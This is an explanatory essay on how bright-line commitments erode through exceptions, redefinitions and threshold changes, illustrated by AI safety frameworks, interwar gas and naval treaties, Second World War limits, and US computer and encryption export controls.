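# How bright-line commitments erode through exceptions, redefinitions and quiet revisions

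## What a bright-line commitment is and how it can loosen

A bright-line commitment is a rule or promise that forbids or requires something outright, so that anyone can tell whether its maker has kept it. Examples include "no poison gas" and an AI company's promise not to train a model past a stated level of capability until stated safeguards are in place. Governments have made such commitments about weapons since the nineteenth century and about exports since the early Cold War. More recently, social media companies have made them about what users may post, and AI companies about which models they will build, sell or release. AI companies put theirs in safety frameworks, which are published policies that match model capabilities to the safeguards they require.

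A bright-line commitment can end openly, through a breach or a withdrawal. It can also erode, meaning that the rule, or at least its name, survives, but after a change it allows some of what its authors meant it to prevent. Erosion is hard to tell from routine maintenance because the same edit can be either, depending on the circumstances.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards, and a bright line is a rule. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) illustrates the difference with speed limits. Under a limit of 65 miles per hour, driving at 66 is illegal and driving at 65 is legal, whatever the road or weather. "Drive no faster than is reasonable" is a standard, and a judge has to decide afterwards whether the driver's speed was reasonable in the conditions. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the difference as one of timing, because lawmakers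 decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while the content of a standard is decided only after someone has acted.

Rules are harder to write, because someone has to think through the cases in advance, but easier to apply. They are also too lax in some cases and too strict in others. Korobkin imagines a ban on night-time noise above 100 decibels. Someone could still play a stereo at 99 decibels next to a sleeping neighbour's window, and the ban may even encourage this, as people shift to the loudest noise still allowed. On the other hand, a rule that every manufacturer must install a certain safety device applies even to a manufacturer whose design makes the device useless.

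Rules also become outdated. A device that was too expensive to be worth requiring one year may be worth it the next. A standard that requires "cost-justified" precautions adjusts to this without amendment, but a rule has to be rewritten. So where a line depends on technology, some rewriting is a normal part of having a rule.

Standards are hard to apply to oneself because people judge their own cases kindly. In experiments that Korobkin describes, people read the facts of a lawsuit, played either the plaintiff or the defendant, and thought the facts favoured their own side. A driver told only to drive reasonably will probably conclude that he does. A company deciding in the week of a launch whether its own product is "reasonably safe" would probably be similarly lenient, which is a good part of the case for fixing a number beforehand.

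Exceptions do not by themselves turn a rule into a standard. Kaplow distinguishes how complicated a law is from when its content is set, so a rule with five exceptions, all written in advance, is still a rule. Korobkin focuses on predictability. If courts occasionally excuse a driver who sped to avoid a collision, the speed limit is a slightly impure rule. If judges excuse speeding often and unpredictably, or the police enforce the limit at random, it works as a standard even though it is posted as a number. Standards can also harden back into rules. H2O's *Crystals and Mud in Property Law*, a casebook chapter built around an essay by the legal scholar Carol Rose, describes a cycle in mortgage law in which courts and legislatures soften hard rules to protect debtors, pressure builds for new clear rules, and those rules acquire exceptions of their own.

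### Why people bind themselves with lines

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argues that two opponents who cannot fully negotiate stop at conspicuous places. A bargainer who has been demanding 60 per cent can fall back to 50 and hold there. If he falls back to 49, the other side will assume that he will keep sliding. He can hold at 50, even if it is no fairer than 49, because it is the only nearby figure that answers the question "If not here, where?"

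Schelling reads the non-use of gas in the Second World War the same way. Two enemies guessing at each other's intentions could both settle on "no gas", but they would have had little chance of settling on the same partial limit, because "some gas" leaves open how much, where and under what circumstances. They could have allowed gas only against soldiers, only by the defending side, or only after a warning. Some of these limits might have made sense, and some might have been more impartial than a total ban. Schelling says something similar about national borders. An army that crosses one has usually passed the last line that both sides would recognise, so the defender has no reason to think it will stop.

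Schelling concluded from such cases that limits of kind hold better than limits of degree. He also thought people could deliberately weaken a limit of kind. By the late 1950s, the effects of small nuclear weapons overlapped with those of ordinary artillery, and in his view the remaining distinction rested mostly on a shared tradition of treating them as different. Governments could strengthen that tradition, or weaken it by talking and acting as if nuclear weapons were just more weapons. President Eisenhower talked this way in March 1955 when he said he saw no reason not to use them "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else." In his Nobel lecture, quoted in *Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize Speech*, Schelling agreed with the historian McGeorge Bundy that the remark was more an exhortation than a policy decision.

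Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, gives a homelier picture of how a line gives way. A child who has orders not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet submerged. He is not yet "in". He stands up, and no more of him is wet than before. Then he wades, a little deeper each time, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Schelling calls the adult version "tactics of erosion": a small trespass that the trespasser can disown if anyone objects, and that becomes a precedent if nobody does. (Why onlookers let such steps pass is the subject of experiments on gradual change and of the legal scholar Eugene Volokh's work on slippery slopes.)

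This is a theory with illustrations. Schelling himself wrote that the facts of a limited war in Korea and no gas in the Second World War were better evidence that war can have limits than his own reasoning was. His argument also concerns two adversaries who both want to avoid something worse. A company making a promise to the public has no such opponent, though its staff, rivals and regulators do form expectations about where it will stop. If the argument carries over, it suggests that numerical thresholds on test scores are hard to hold, because they are limits of degree. A round number like 50 stands out somewhat, but a company that has moved to 55 has no obvious reason not to move to 60.

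The psychiatrist George Ainslie came to clear lines from the study of addiction and self-control. In his account, people discount a delayed reward roughly in proportion to one plus the delay, which makes them impatient at short range and sensible at long range. Suppose someone can have a reward worth 60 today or one worth 100 tomorrow. With the delay in days, the choice today is between 60 and 100/2 = 50, and he takes the 60. A week earlier he would have preferred to wait, since 100/9 is more than 60/8. Now suppose that the same choice comes up every day, and that he treats today's decision as settling the next ten:

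- ten small rewards: 60 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10) ≈ 176
- ten large rewards: 100 × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/11) ≈ 202

Seen this way, waiting is the better choice. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a personal rule works in Ainslie's account, by tying today's choice to all the later ones. The rule fails when the person finds a reason why today does not count, because the choice is then again only 60 against 50. "No drinks" leaves less room for such reasons than "drink moderately".

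The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole later modelled this formally in *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004). They found that such self-control is limited by how far people can misremember or explain away their own conduct. The analogy with organisations is loose, because a company has no single discount curve. Still, a firm with a finished product and an unfinished safety check would benefit from launching now, while any harm from skipping the check would come later. It can also easily find reasons to treat the launch as an exception.

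### Ten ways to loosen one rule

Suppose a company publishes the rule "we will not release a model scoring above 50 on test T". The test has 100 questions on a dangerous skill, and the score is the number of right answers. The company then builds a model that scores 62. The model could still reach the market, or get closer to it, in at least ten ways.

| Way | What happens | What the company may now release |
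|---|---|---|
| Exception | The company writes a class of cases out of the rule: "except to government customers" | Any model, at any score, to any government |
| Waiver | The board permits this one release | The 62 model; the next model above 50 needs its own permission |
| Redefinition | "Release" now covers only models that people can download; or the company counts one attempt per question where it used to count the best of ten, and the model's score drops to 46 | Online access to any model; or, under the new count, the 62 model in any form |
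| Threshold change | 50 becomes 70 | Any model scoring up to 70 |
| Reinterpretation | The text stays the same, but the company now takes "scoring" to mean scoring with safety filters switched on, which cuts 62 to 12 | Any model whose filters keep its score at 50 or below, whatever it can do without them |
| Escape clause | The rule always contained the words "unless a competitor has released such a model", and a rival now releases one that scores 55 | The 62 model, and equally one that scores 90 |
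| Weaker wording | "Will not release" becomes "will aim not to release" | Any model, if the company can say that it tried |
| Relocation | The number moves out of the policy, which only the board can amend, into guidance that staff can edit | Nothing new on the first day; after that, whatever the staff decide |
| Non-enforcement | The company releases the 62 model and nobody acts, or staff stop running the test | On paper nothing new; in practice any model |
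| Open exit | The company announces that it is withdrawing the rule | Any model |

These differ a good deal in how much they allow. The new threshold still stops a model scoring 71. Once a rival has triggered the escape clause, the commitment no longer stops any model, and a company that relies on the clause has still kept the commitment as written. Some exceptions may even help a rule last by easing the pressure on it.

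The ten also differ in how easily an outsider can spot them. Anyone who compares two versions of the policy will notice that 50 has become 70. A new way of counting attempts is easier to miss because the number in the rule stays the same, and a reinterpretation doesn't change the text.

Small changes also add up. Suppose the new count takes 16 points off every model's score, as it did for the model that fell from 62 to 46, and a year later the company raises the threshold from 50 to 60. The published threshold has risen by 10 points, but measured the old way it has risen by 26, from 50 to 76.

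Unlike the other routes, open exit leaves no rule in place, so it is not erosion in the strict sense. It is also the only route that nobody can overlook. Schelling argues that leaving a commitment always hurts whoever made it, because it discredits the other commitments they would still like people to believe. A company that wants to be free of a rule therefore has some reason to prefer a quieter route.

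### Erosion, violation and repair

If the company releases the 62 model while the rule stands unchanged, it violates its commitment, and anyone can show this by pointing to the rule. With erosion, the rule changes to allow the release, so pointing to it no longer shows a violation. Non-enforcement falls between violation and erosion. A single unpunished release is a violation, but after several in a row people stop expecting the rule to apply.

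Repair is harder to distinguish from erosion, because both may change the text in exactly the same way. The move from 50 to 70 could be either, and a reader couldn't tell which from the numbers alone. It is a repair if the company finds that many of the test's questions have leaked onto the internet, so that models without the dangerous skill can score 62 from memory, and it publishes the evidence, raises the threshold and adds a second, unleaked test under an equally strict rule. It is erosion if nothing is wrong with the test and the company raises the threshold because a launch is two weeks away.

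*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some AI companies had made their commitments weaker or less specific between versions of their safety frameworks without a clear justification. Some of those changes may have corrected badly calibrated promises, and the companies' internal practice may not have changed. But without a change log or stated reasons, an outside observer can hardly tell whether a company has adapted its policy or weakened it.

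Four questions help to sort one case from another.

1. **Does the rule now allow what its authors wrote it to stop?** This depends on the purpose of the rule as well as its words. If the authors wanted to keep a dangerous skill out of public hands, online access to the 62 model defeats the rule even if the company no longer calls it a "release".

2. **Did the reason for the rule change?** A leaked test is a change in the reason. A rival's launch is a harder case. It may well mean that holding back achieves less than it used to, but it does not make the company's own model any safer.

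3. **Did the author announce the change and give reasons?** *Silent Revision* (2026) turns part of this into a measurement: the share of material changes to a safety framework that the developer's own account of the revision does not identify. Candour does not settle the first question, however. When Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, it published its reasoning at length, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* contrasts this with the unexplained changes elsewhere. An explained weakening is still a weakening, but critics can at least argue with the explanation.

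4. **Did anything of equal force replace it?** If the company gives up its limit of 50 and instead lets an outside auditor block any release, the new commitment may well bind it more tightly than the old one. If it offers to "consult experts" before each release, it can hear them out and release the model anyway.

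## Gas, submarine, bombing and battleship limits, 1899 to 1945

Governments agreed on a limited ban on gas weapons at The Hague in July 1899, nearly sixteen years before any army used gas on a large scale. The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* (International Committee of the Red Cross) prohibited signatories from using "projectiles the sole object of which" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The ban applied only in a war between signatories, and it lapsed as soon as a non-signatory joined either side.

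On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German troops opened thousands of cylinders and let the wind carry chlorine into the French lines. The 1899 Hague declaration banned only projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or deleterious gases, so a defender of the attack could say that the ban did not cover gas released from cylinders. The words "sole object" left a second gap, since a shell that threw shrapnel as well as gas had two objects.

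The Hague Regulations of 1899 separately prohibited poison, and the commentary in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* treats the gas declaration as one application of that older rule. On this reading, the cylinder attack was illegal even if the declaration did not cover it. Much of the trouble came from the drafting, which named a delivery device when the aim was to prevent the use of gas. Under its own terms, the declaration ceased to bind anyone in that war by April 1917 at the latest, when the United States, which had never joined it, entered. It stayed in force for later wars.

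### From "no gas" to "no gas first"

The obvious fix was to ban gas however an army delivered it, but military experts wanted a narrower rule. Zanders (2026), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, describes a subcommittee at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22 which concluded that the only workable rule was to forbid gas against cities and other large groups of non-combatants, leaving armies free to use it against each other. Schelling thought two enemies would struggle to settle on a "some gas" rule of this kind. The American delegation overrode the experts and proposed a complete ban, and the other powers agreed. Their treaty never came into force because France objected to its rules on submarines and refused to ratify it.

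Delegates at Geneva reused the wording in the Protocol they signed on 17 June 1925. It covers "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and all analogous liquids, materials or devices, including gas cylinders and mixed shells. At Poland's insistence it also covers germ warfare. But the parties were bound only "as between themselves" and remained free to make and store gas.

Zanders draws two consequences from those three words. A party may use gas against an enemy that never joined, including a colony or an insurgent group, and it may reply in kind if an enemy that did join breaks the promise. Many governments spelled this out in reservations when they ratified, as France did in May 1926, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The usual reservation went further than the Protocol by releasing the reserving state towards any country whose *allies* used gas. Britain had a reservation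 of this type, so a single Italian gas attack in 1940 would have freed it to use gas against Germany, even if Germany had kept its word.

NTI calls the result a "no-first-use agreement". Calling it "erosion" would be harsh, because the governments stated their reservations openly at the outset. A state that gave up the right to retaliate would also have had to trust enemies that the Protocol still allowed to stockpile the weapons. "No gas first" still prohibits a kind of act rather than limiting how much gas a state may use. Its weakness is that it depends on who used gas first, which is often disputed in war. Most parties have since withdrawn their reservations, which conflicted with the later treaties banning biological and chemical weapons altogether.

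### The 35,000-ton battleship

The naval treaties limited quantities, so most of the loosening came from how those quantities were measured. The Washington treaty of February 1922, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), capped new battleships at 35,000 tons and their guns at 16 inches. It also capped total battleship replacement tonnage at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

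The treaty measured ships by "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition and stores, ready for sea but without fuel or reserve feed water (spare water for the boilers). Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, points out that no ship ever sailed in that condition, but the definition was a useful compromise. A navy that has to cross the Pacific needs more fuel than one that stays in the Mediterranean, so counting fuel would have forced it to give up guns and armour for range. For example, two hypothetical ships of 35,000 tons by the treaty measure could load 2,000 and 5,000 tons of fuel and feed water, put to sea at 37,000 and 40,000 tons, and both be legal. This made the limit looser than it sounded, but every signatory knew that when it signed.

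The treaty also let navies modernise the old battleships they kept by adding underwater bulges against torpedoes and deck armour against bombs, as long as each ship gained no more than 3,000 tons. This was reasonable, since aircraft and submarines had become more dangerous. But the United States was to keep 18 battleships, so it could add up to 54,000 tons in total, more than the tonnage of one and a half new ships. Japan's *Mutsu*, listed at 33,800 tons, could grow to 36,800 under a literal reading of the text, which was more than any new ship was allowed.

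Redefinition made the rule on aircraft carriers stricter. The 1922 definition of an "aircraft carrier" covered only ships of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller carriers fell outside the carrier limits. The next treaty, the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (NavWeaps), restricted the guns on carriers of 10,000 tons or less. The 1936 London treaty then extended the definition to carriers "whatever their displacement".

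Some governments broke the tonnage limits outright, without relying on a loophole. Italy declared its battleship *Littorio* at 35,000 tons, but it came out at more than 40,000. Germany, which had accepted the same ceiling in an agreement with Britain, did much the same with *Bismarck*, at roughly 41,000. Among cruisers, Naval Gazing singles out Japan's *Mogami* class as probably the worst offenders. These were clear violations, but they were hard to prove because the Washington treaty provided for no inspections and each government reported its own ships' tonnage, length, beam and draught. A hull 750 feet long and 105 feet wide sinks about a foot deeper for every 1,500 tons, so 5,000 hidden tons would add three or four feet to its draught.

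The United States, Britain and France signed the 1936 treaty, but Japan did not. The text, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, kept the 35,000-ton limit and cut the largest gun to 14 inches. It also provided for loosening the gun limit to 16 inches again if any of the Washington powers failed to accept the smaller gun by 1 April 1937 at the latest. Japan did not accept it, so the higher limit applied.

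Under Article 25, if an outside power authorised, built or acquired a ship above the tonnage limits, each party could depart from them as far as it thought its security required. It first had to tell the others exactly what it planned and why, consult them, and wait three months. In 1938 Japan declined to tell the three governments what it was building. They took the refusal as sufficient grounds to depart from the limits, and that June they agreed on a new one of 45,000 tons. Japan was indeed secretly building *Yamato*, a ship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

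| Date | Largest new battleship | Largest gun | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 35,000 tons | 16 inches | Washington treaty |
| 1936 (signed) | 35,000 tons | 14 inches | London treaty |
| April 1937 | 35,000 tons | 16 inches | Japan had not accepted 14 inches |
| June 1938 | 45,000 tons | 16 inches | Parties used Article 25 |
| War | No limit for a party that suspends the treaty | No limit for a party that suspends the treaty | Article 24 |

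The parties still had a limit after using Article 25, at least for the first year, because they had to justify how far they would go and ended up with a new common number. The drafters also tried to keep the use of one clause from triggering the use of another. Article 26 let a party change its yearly building programme if circumstances changed, but lawful building by another party did not count as such a change.

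### Three limits in one war

The naval treaties governed what states built in peacetime. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro 1994) compares three limits on Britain's and Germany's conduct during the war. Submarines were not to sink merchant or passenger ships without providing for the safety of the people aboard, bombers were to spare civilians, and neither side was to use gas. In September 1939, both governments wanted all three limits to hold, and both considered all three kinds of attack militarily significant. Because the cases come from a single war, differences in the stakes cannot explain why two limits collapsed and one lasted.

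Differences in the legal texts do not explain it either. The submarine rule was in a 1930 treaty that the major powers, including Britain and Germany, had reaffirmed in 1936, and it was the first to be abandoned. The bombing limit had no treaty behind it. The ICRC's *Declaration (IV,1)* records that the Hague powers had once banned dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years. Britain and Germany agreed at the start of the war not to bomb undefended civilians and cities. For gas, they had the Geneva Protocol and exchanged new pledges.

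Legro concentrates on accidents and asks why some led to escalation while others had no consequences. He attributes the difference to military culture, meaning an armed service's settled beliefs about the right way to fight. A service that believes in a weapon will treat an accident as proof that the enemy has broken the limit, while one that dislikes the weapon will look for reasons to overlook the accident.

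**Submarines.** On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the German submarine U-30 torpedoed the British liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people. The evening was clear, Hitler had ordered restraint, and U-30's captain was in no danger, but his service had trained him to attack shipping aggressively. Britain assumed the sinking was deliberate and took defensive measures, some of which went against the spirit of the submarine rule. German submariners cited those measures as a reason to drop the rule, and by October Germany was largely ignoring it when attacking British shipping.

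A German naval staff memo from that September is a small example of this erosion. It proposed that the leadership give "silent approval" to sinking darkened ships without warning in areas where only British vessels sailed, provided that captains wrote in their war diaries that they had mistaken the ships for warships. Dönitz, the submarine commander, later testified that the navy never issued such an order, though one of his biographers calls it official policy.

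The British navy trusted in battleships and looked down on submarine attacks on trade. In its first submarine accident of the war, one British submarine sank another. In December 1939 HMS *Salmon* found the German liner *Bremen* at 2,000 yards, surfaced, and ordered it to stop, as the rule required, but a German aircraft drove *Salmon* off. *Bremen* was carrying troops, so *Salmon* could lawfully have sunk it.

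**Bombing.** Here the roles were reversed. British bombers hit Mönchengladbach on the night of 11 May 1940, perhaps without authority, and four days later the government approved a wider offensive against Germany. The Germans did not reply in kind. Their air force existed mainly to support the army and was busy in France. On 24 August twelve German bombers missed their targets east of London and hit the city, killing four people. The next day Churchill called for retaliation, and about 100 bombers set out for Berlin. He had been asking about a raid on Berlin since July. The Royal Air Force had argued for two decades that bombing cities would break an enemy's morale, and had prepared for that kind of war.

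**Gas.** Either side could have used many incidents as a pretext for using gas. Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło in 1939 used mustard gas and killed several Germans. The German army assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and its chief of staff stopped the foreign ministry from using the story as propaganda. In 1941 German units sent in five reports of Soviet gas attacks, but their superiors found the evidence insufficient, although twelve soldiers had mustard wounds. In December 1943 German bombs hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard bombs in the Italian port of Bari. The gas contributed to the deaths of some 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers, and the Allies tried to cover it up. Three years earlier, British commanders had feared that Italy would use gas in Ethiopia, and London had told them that if it did, "Publicity should not (repeat not) be given to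 the fact."

### Why gas stayed out of battle

Legro scores his explanation against three others on seven cases: three from submarine warfare, two from bombing and two from gas.

| Explanation | When it expects a limit to break | Correct out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | By accident, where fighting is intense and confused | 2, with 1 unclear |
| Security dilemma | Where each side gains by striking first | 2, with 1 unclear |
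| Traditional organisation theory | Wherever a service has routines for the weapon | 3 |
| Military culture | Where the weapon suits a service's idea of war | 7 |

Seven out of seven is weaker evidence than it looks. Legro proposed the culture theory himself and assigned every prediction knowing how the cases had turned out. One of the seven is the British submarine sunk by its own side, which broke no limit. Germany counts as restrained in bombing because of its conduct in the spring and summer of 1940, before its air force began months of heavy attacks on London.

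The most familiar explanation for the absence of gas is deterrence, which is not one of the four. Both sides had gas, and each expected the other to retaliate in kind. In 1942 the British army preferred to ignore Japanese gas attacks in China, partly because it feared that retaliation would lead to gas attacks on India. The exceptions also fit deterrence well, since Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36 and Japan used it in China, both against opponents who could not answer in kind. But fear of retaliation did not prevent the bombing of London and Berlin. And in 1944, when India was no longer at risk, the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence that Japan had used gas.

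Another possibility is that gas was not very useful. It clogged supply lines and slowed the fast attacks that the German army relied on, and the British air force did not want to give up bomb loads for it. Yet British trials in December 1939 found gas "a potential weapon of great value", and in 1944 British planners thought it might break a stalemate in Italy or France. A service's culture also shapes what it finds useful, so the two are hard to separate. The best evidence that culture matters in its own right comes from the British navy's approach to submarines. Until the late 1930s the navy expected its main enemy to be Japan, an island country open to blockade, and it could not afford enough battleships for the Pacific. Yet it never seriously considered using cheaper submarines.

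Probably all three played a part, with deterrence giving both governments a reason to hold back and military distaste making it easy for them to overlook incidents. The limit held only between certain enemies and only on the battlefield, while Germany murdered prisoners with gas on an enormous scale. Schelling's point that "no gas" is easy to recognise still stands, but it doesn't fully explain why the limit lasted. Someone did cross the line at Jasło, and it held afterwards because the German army chose to treat the crossing as a mistake.

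The submarine rule and the bombing pledge broke down through reprisals, as each side pointed to what the other had done, or seemed to have done. Neither government rewrote them to permit what followed. Article 25 of the naval treaty required a government that wanted to answer a rival's oversized battleship to give its reasons and wait three months, but Churchill called for the raid on Berlin within a day of the bombs falling on London.

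## Export limits on computers and encryption, 1949 to 2006

Article 25 was meant to make a government give reasons and wait before it loosened a limit, and in 1997 the US Congress tried to do the same for limits on exports of fast computers. By then, Western governments had been restricting exports to communist countries for almost fifty years.

### CoCom's lists and exceptions

The United States, Britain, France and four other European countries set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in November 1949. Japan, Canada and most of the rest of NATO joined over the next few years. CoCom had no founding treaty. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), the members probably had only a gentlemen's agreement to follow their unanimous decisions.

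CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, nuclear materials and industrial goods with military uses, such as jet engines and computers. The industrial list caused most of the arguments. Its strictest part named goods that members would not sell to the communist bloc without CoCom's permission. By one estimate, this embargo list had 285 items in January 1952 (during the Korean War), 118 in July 1958 and 149 in 1976.

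A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item applied through its government, and CoCom considered the request at a weekly meeting in Paris, where any member could block it. CoCom called these permissions "exceptions", but each covered a single sale, so they were waivers. From 1974 to 1977 CoCom approved about 98 per cent of the requests it decided (4,609 approved and 101 refused). The value of approved sales rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, before adjusting for inflation. Computers made up most of that value in the later years.

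These numbers understate the embargo's effect. In 1976 firms withdrew requests worth $187 million, more than the $162 million that CoCom approved, and they presumably never applied for sales they had no hope of making. But governments sometimes kept awkward cases from CoCom altogether. Members could also declare a national interest and go ahead after a refusal, though they did so only about a dozen times in thirty years.

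The US government pressed for the strictest embargo and objected in 30 of the 31 cases that CoCom refused in 1977. Yet American firms, which led the world in computers, accounted for about half of the exceptions. In the early years the government had another reason to allow exceptions. The Battle Act required it to cut off aid to allies that shipped embargoed goods, and an approved exception gave the President grounds for continuing the aid.

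CoCom closed in 1994. Members of its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, still agree on common lists but cannot veto each other's sales (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*).

### From 195 to 190,000

The United States set its export limit on computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which engineers calculated from a machine's design. In 1992 an exporter needed a licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS. From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan, in tier 1, could buy without a licence, while Iran, Iraq and North Korea, in tier 4, could buy almost nothing. Most of the controversy was about tier 3, which included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel.

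The table shows the limit for tier 3, though the first two rows predate the tiers. Most of the processor speeds come from *Export Controls* (1999), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

| Announced | Licence needed above, civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Ordinary machines at about that time (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 | About 6 for Intel's 386, a chip from 1985 |
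| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | PC chips well below 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | PC chips well below 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | 1,710 to 2,469 for one new processor; 8,983 for a server with eight |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 1,750 for one Pentium III Xeon; 12,251 for eight (forecast) |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 2,667 for Intel's next PC chip (forecast) |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 5,000 for two of those chips (forecast) |
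| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 6,500 for one Itanium server chip; 6,000 to 12,000 for most new desktops in 2004 |

The government had a strong case for raising the limit in 1999. AMD and Motorola were selling single processors rated above 2,000 MTOPS, so a threshold that had singled out powerful machines three years earlier now covered a desktop computer. Apple joked about this in a television advertisement that showed tanks surrounding its new Power Mac. Officials can hardly track a product that shops sell by the million the way they can track a few large machines from a few manufacturers. The Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002) states that the limit should sit just above what a risky buyer can already get from non-American sources.

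Faster office machines explain only part of the later increases. Between July 1999 and January 2002, the civilian limit rose from 7,000 to 190,000, a factor of 27, while the score of a single Intel processor rose from about 1,700 to 6,500, a factor of about four. Much of the difference arose because officials used a larger machine for comparison. In 1999 they looked at servers with four and eight processors, and in 2002 they looked at a server with 32. If Itaniums combined about as well as Pentiums did, eight of them would have scored roughly 45,000. Comparison with an eight-processor server would therefore have supported a limit about a quarter as high as the one President Bush chose.

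### Reasons and a waiting period

Congress had tried to slow the increases with the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, enacted in November 1997. Under section 1211, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before they sent a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If any of five agencies objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The President could raise the 2,000 figure only after sending Congress a report and, in the original version, waiting 180 days. The report had to cover the supply of similar computers from other countries, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on US national security.

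The wait applied to this notification figure, and the President could still raise the licensing limit immediately. In August 2000 President Clinton raised it to 28,000 at once, but exporters had to keep giving notice of sales above 12,500 until the end of February 2001. In October 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days. A shorter wait had a practical justification, because chipmakers brought out faster processors every few months. Clinton sent his next report on 19 January 2001, his last full day in office, and the notification figure rose to 85,000 on 20 March.

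The act does not appear to have slowed increases in the limit, which rose twice between 1993 and the act's passage, and five times in the thirty months from July 1999.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) had already criticised the 1996 increase, finding that the Stanford University study behind it lacked evidence that the computers were uncontrollable. GAO then checked the President's reports against the new act and found gaps every time. The 1999 report to Congress discussed how much the United States needed a strong computer industry, but not what foreign armies might do with the machines. It also relied on the computers being "widely available" without defining the term. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) and *Export Controls* (2001) made similar complaints about the next three increases.

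The most damaging review was GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), which examined the increase in the limit to 190,000 MTOPS. The President's report had named ten companies that would be selling 32-processor Itanium servers by early 2002. GAO contacted them and found that by May only one, Unisys, was making such a machine. Commerce officials had not studied foreign supply themselves because, they said, the industry "had made its case informally". Computers at or below the new limit could meet 98 per cent of the Defense Department's computing needs. The Energy Department had concluded a year earlier that machines of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers.

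The State Department accepted that the analysis had gaps but stood by its conclusion. It argued that buyers could link uncontrolled machines into clusters and do almost all weapons work on them, only somewhat more slowly. GAO had made much the same point in 2000. It found clusters running at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, against a limit of 28,000, and called the controls ineffective. But a 2001 Defense Department study found that clusters did not match purpose-built machines, and they were laborious to run. The State Department was probably right that the old limit could not last, but that does not excuse leaving out analysis the act required. Section 1211 set no penalty for an inadequate report.

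The Commerce Department also denied having raised the American threshold. It pointed out that the official control level was still 28,000, as in the Wassenaar Arrangement, and that the President had only widened an exception, which let machines of up to 190,000 go to tier 3 countries without a licence. GAO answered that the practical effect was the same. The control level rose to match the exception in December 2003, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

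### A new unit in 2006

By then few people defended MTOPS as a measure. It counted short operations that cheap chips performed for video and sound, which could make a machine look up to twice as good at scientific work as it was. It also did not distinguish mass-market processors from vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and were more useful for some military work.

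The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with "weighted teraflops". The new formula multiplies the number of 64-bit calculations a processor can do each second, in trillions, by 0.9 for a vector processor or 0.3 for any other kind. A computer's score is the total for all its processors, and the new limit was 0.75. A vector machine reached the limit at 0.83 trillion calculations per second, and a machine with non-vector processors at 2.5 trillion.

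This fixed a bad measure, but it also raised the limit. An 800-megahertz Itanium could do at most 3.2 billion such calculations per second, so the 32-processor server that had set the old limit would score about 32 × 0.0032 × 0.3, or 0.031. On this rough calculation, the new limit was about 24 times higher for machines of that type, an increase that could not be seen by comparing 190,000 with 0.75. The bureau did say openly that it was removing controls on lower-end systems, and it pointed to Chinese clusters that already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers. In *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), GAO again found that the government had not fully met the 1998 act's requirements.

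### Forty bits, fifty-six bits, any number of bits

The United States also limited the encryption its companies could sell abroad, mainly so that its intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign messages. From 1992, companies could get quick approval for certain products with keys of up to 40 bits. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the work of trying them all.

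| Key length | Possible keys | Average search at 90 billion keys per second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 6 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 4.6 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 6 × 10¹⁹ years |

The speed in the table is roughly that of a machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built in 1998 for less than $250,000. The machine found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. Three years earlier, the French researcher Damien Doligez had publicly broken a 40-bit key in eight days with borrowed computer time.

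From January 1997 companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. The government dropped that condition at the end of 1998. In January 2000 it let companies export products with keys of any length to non-government customers in most countries, after a one-time technical review.

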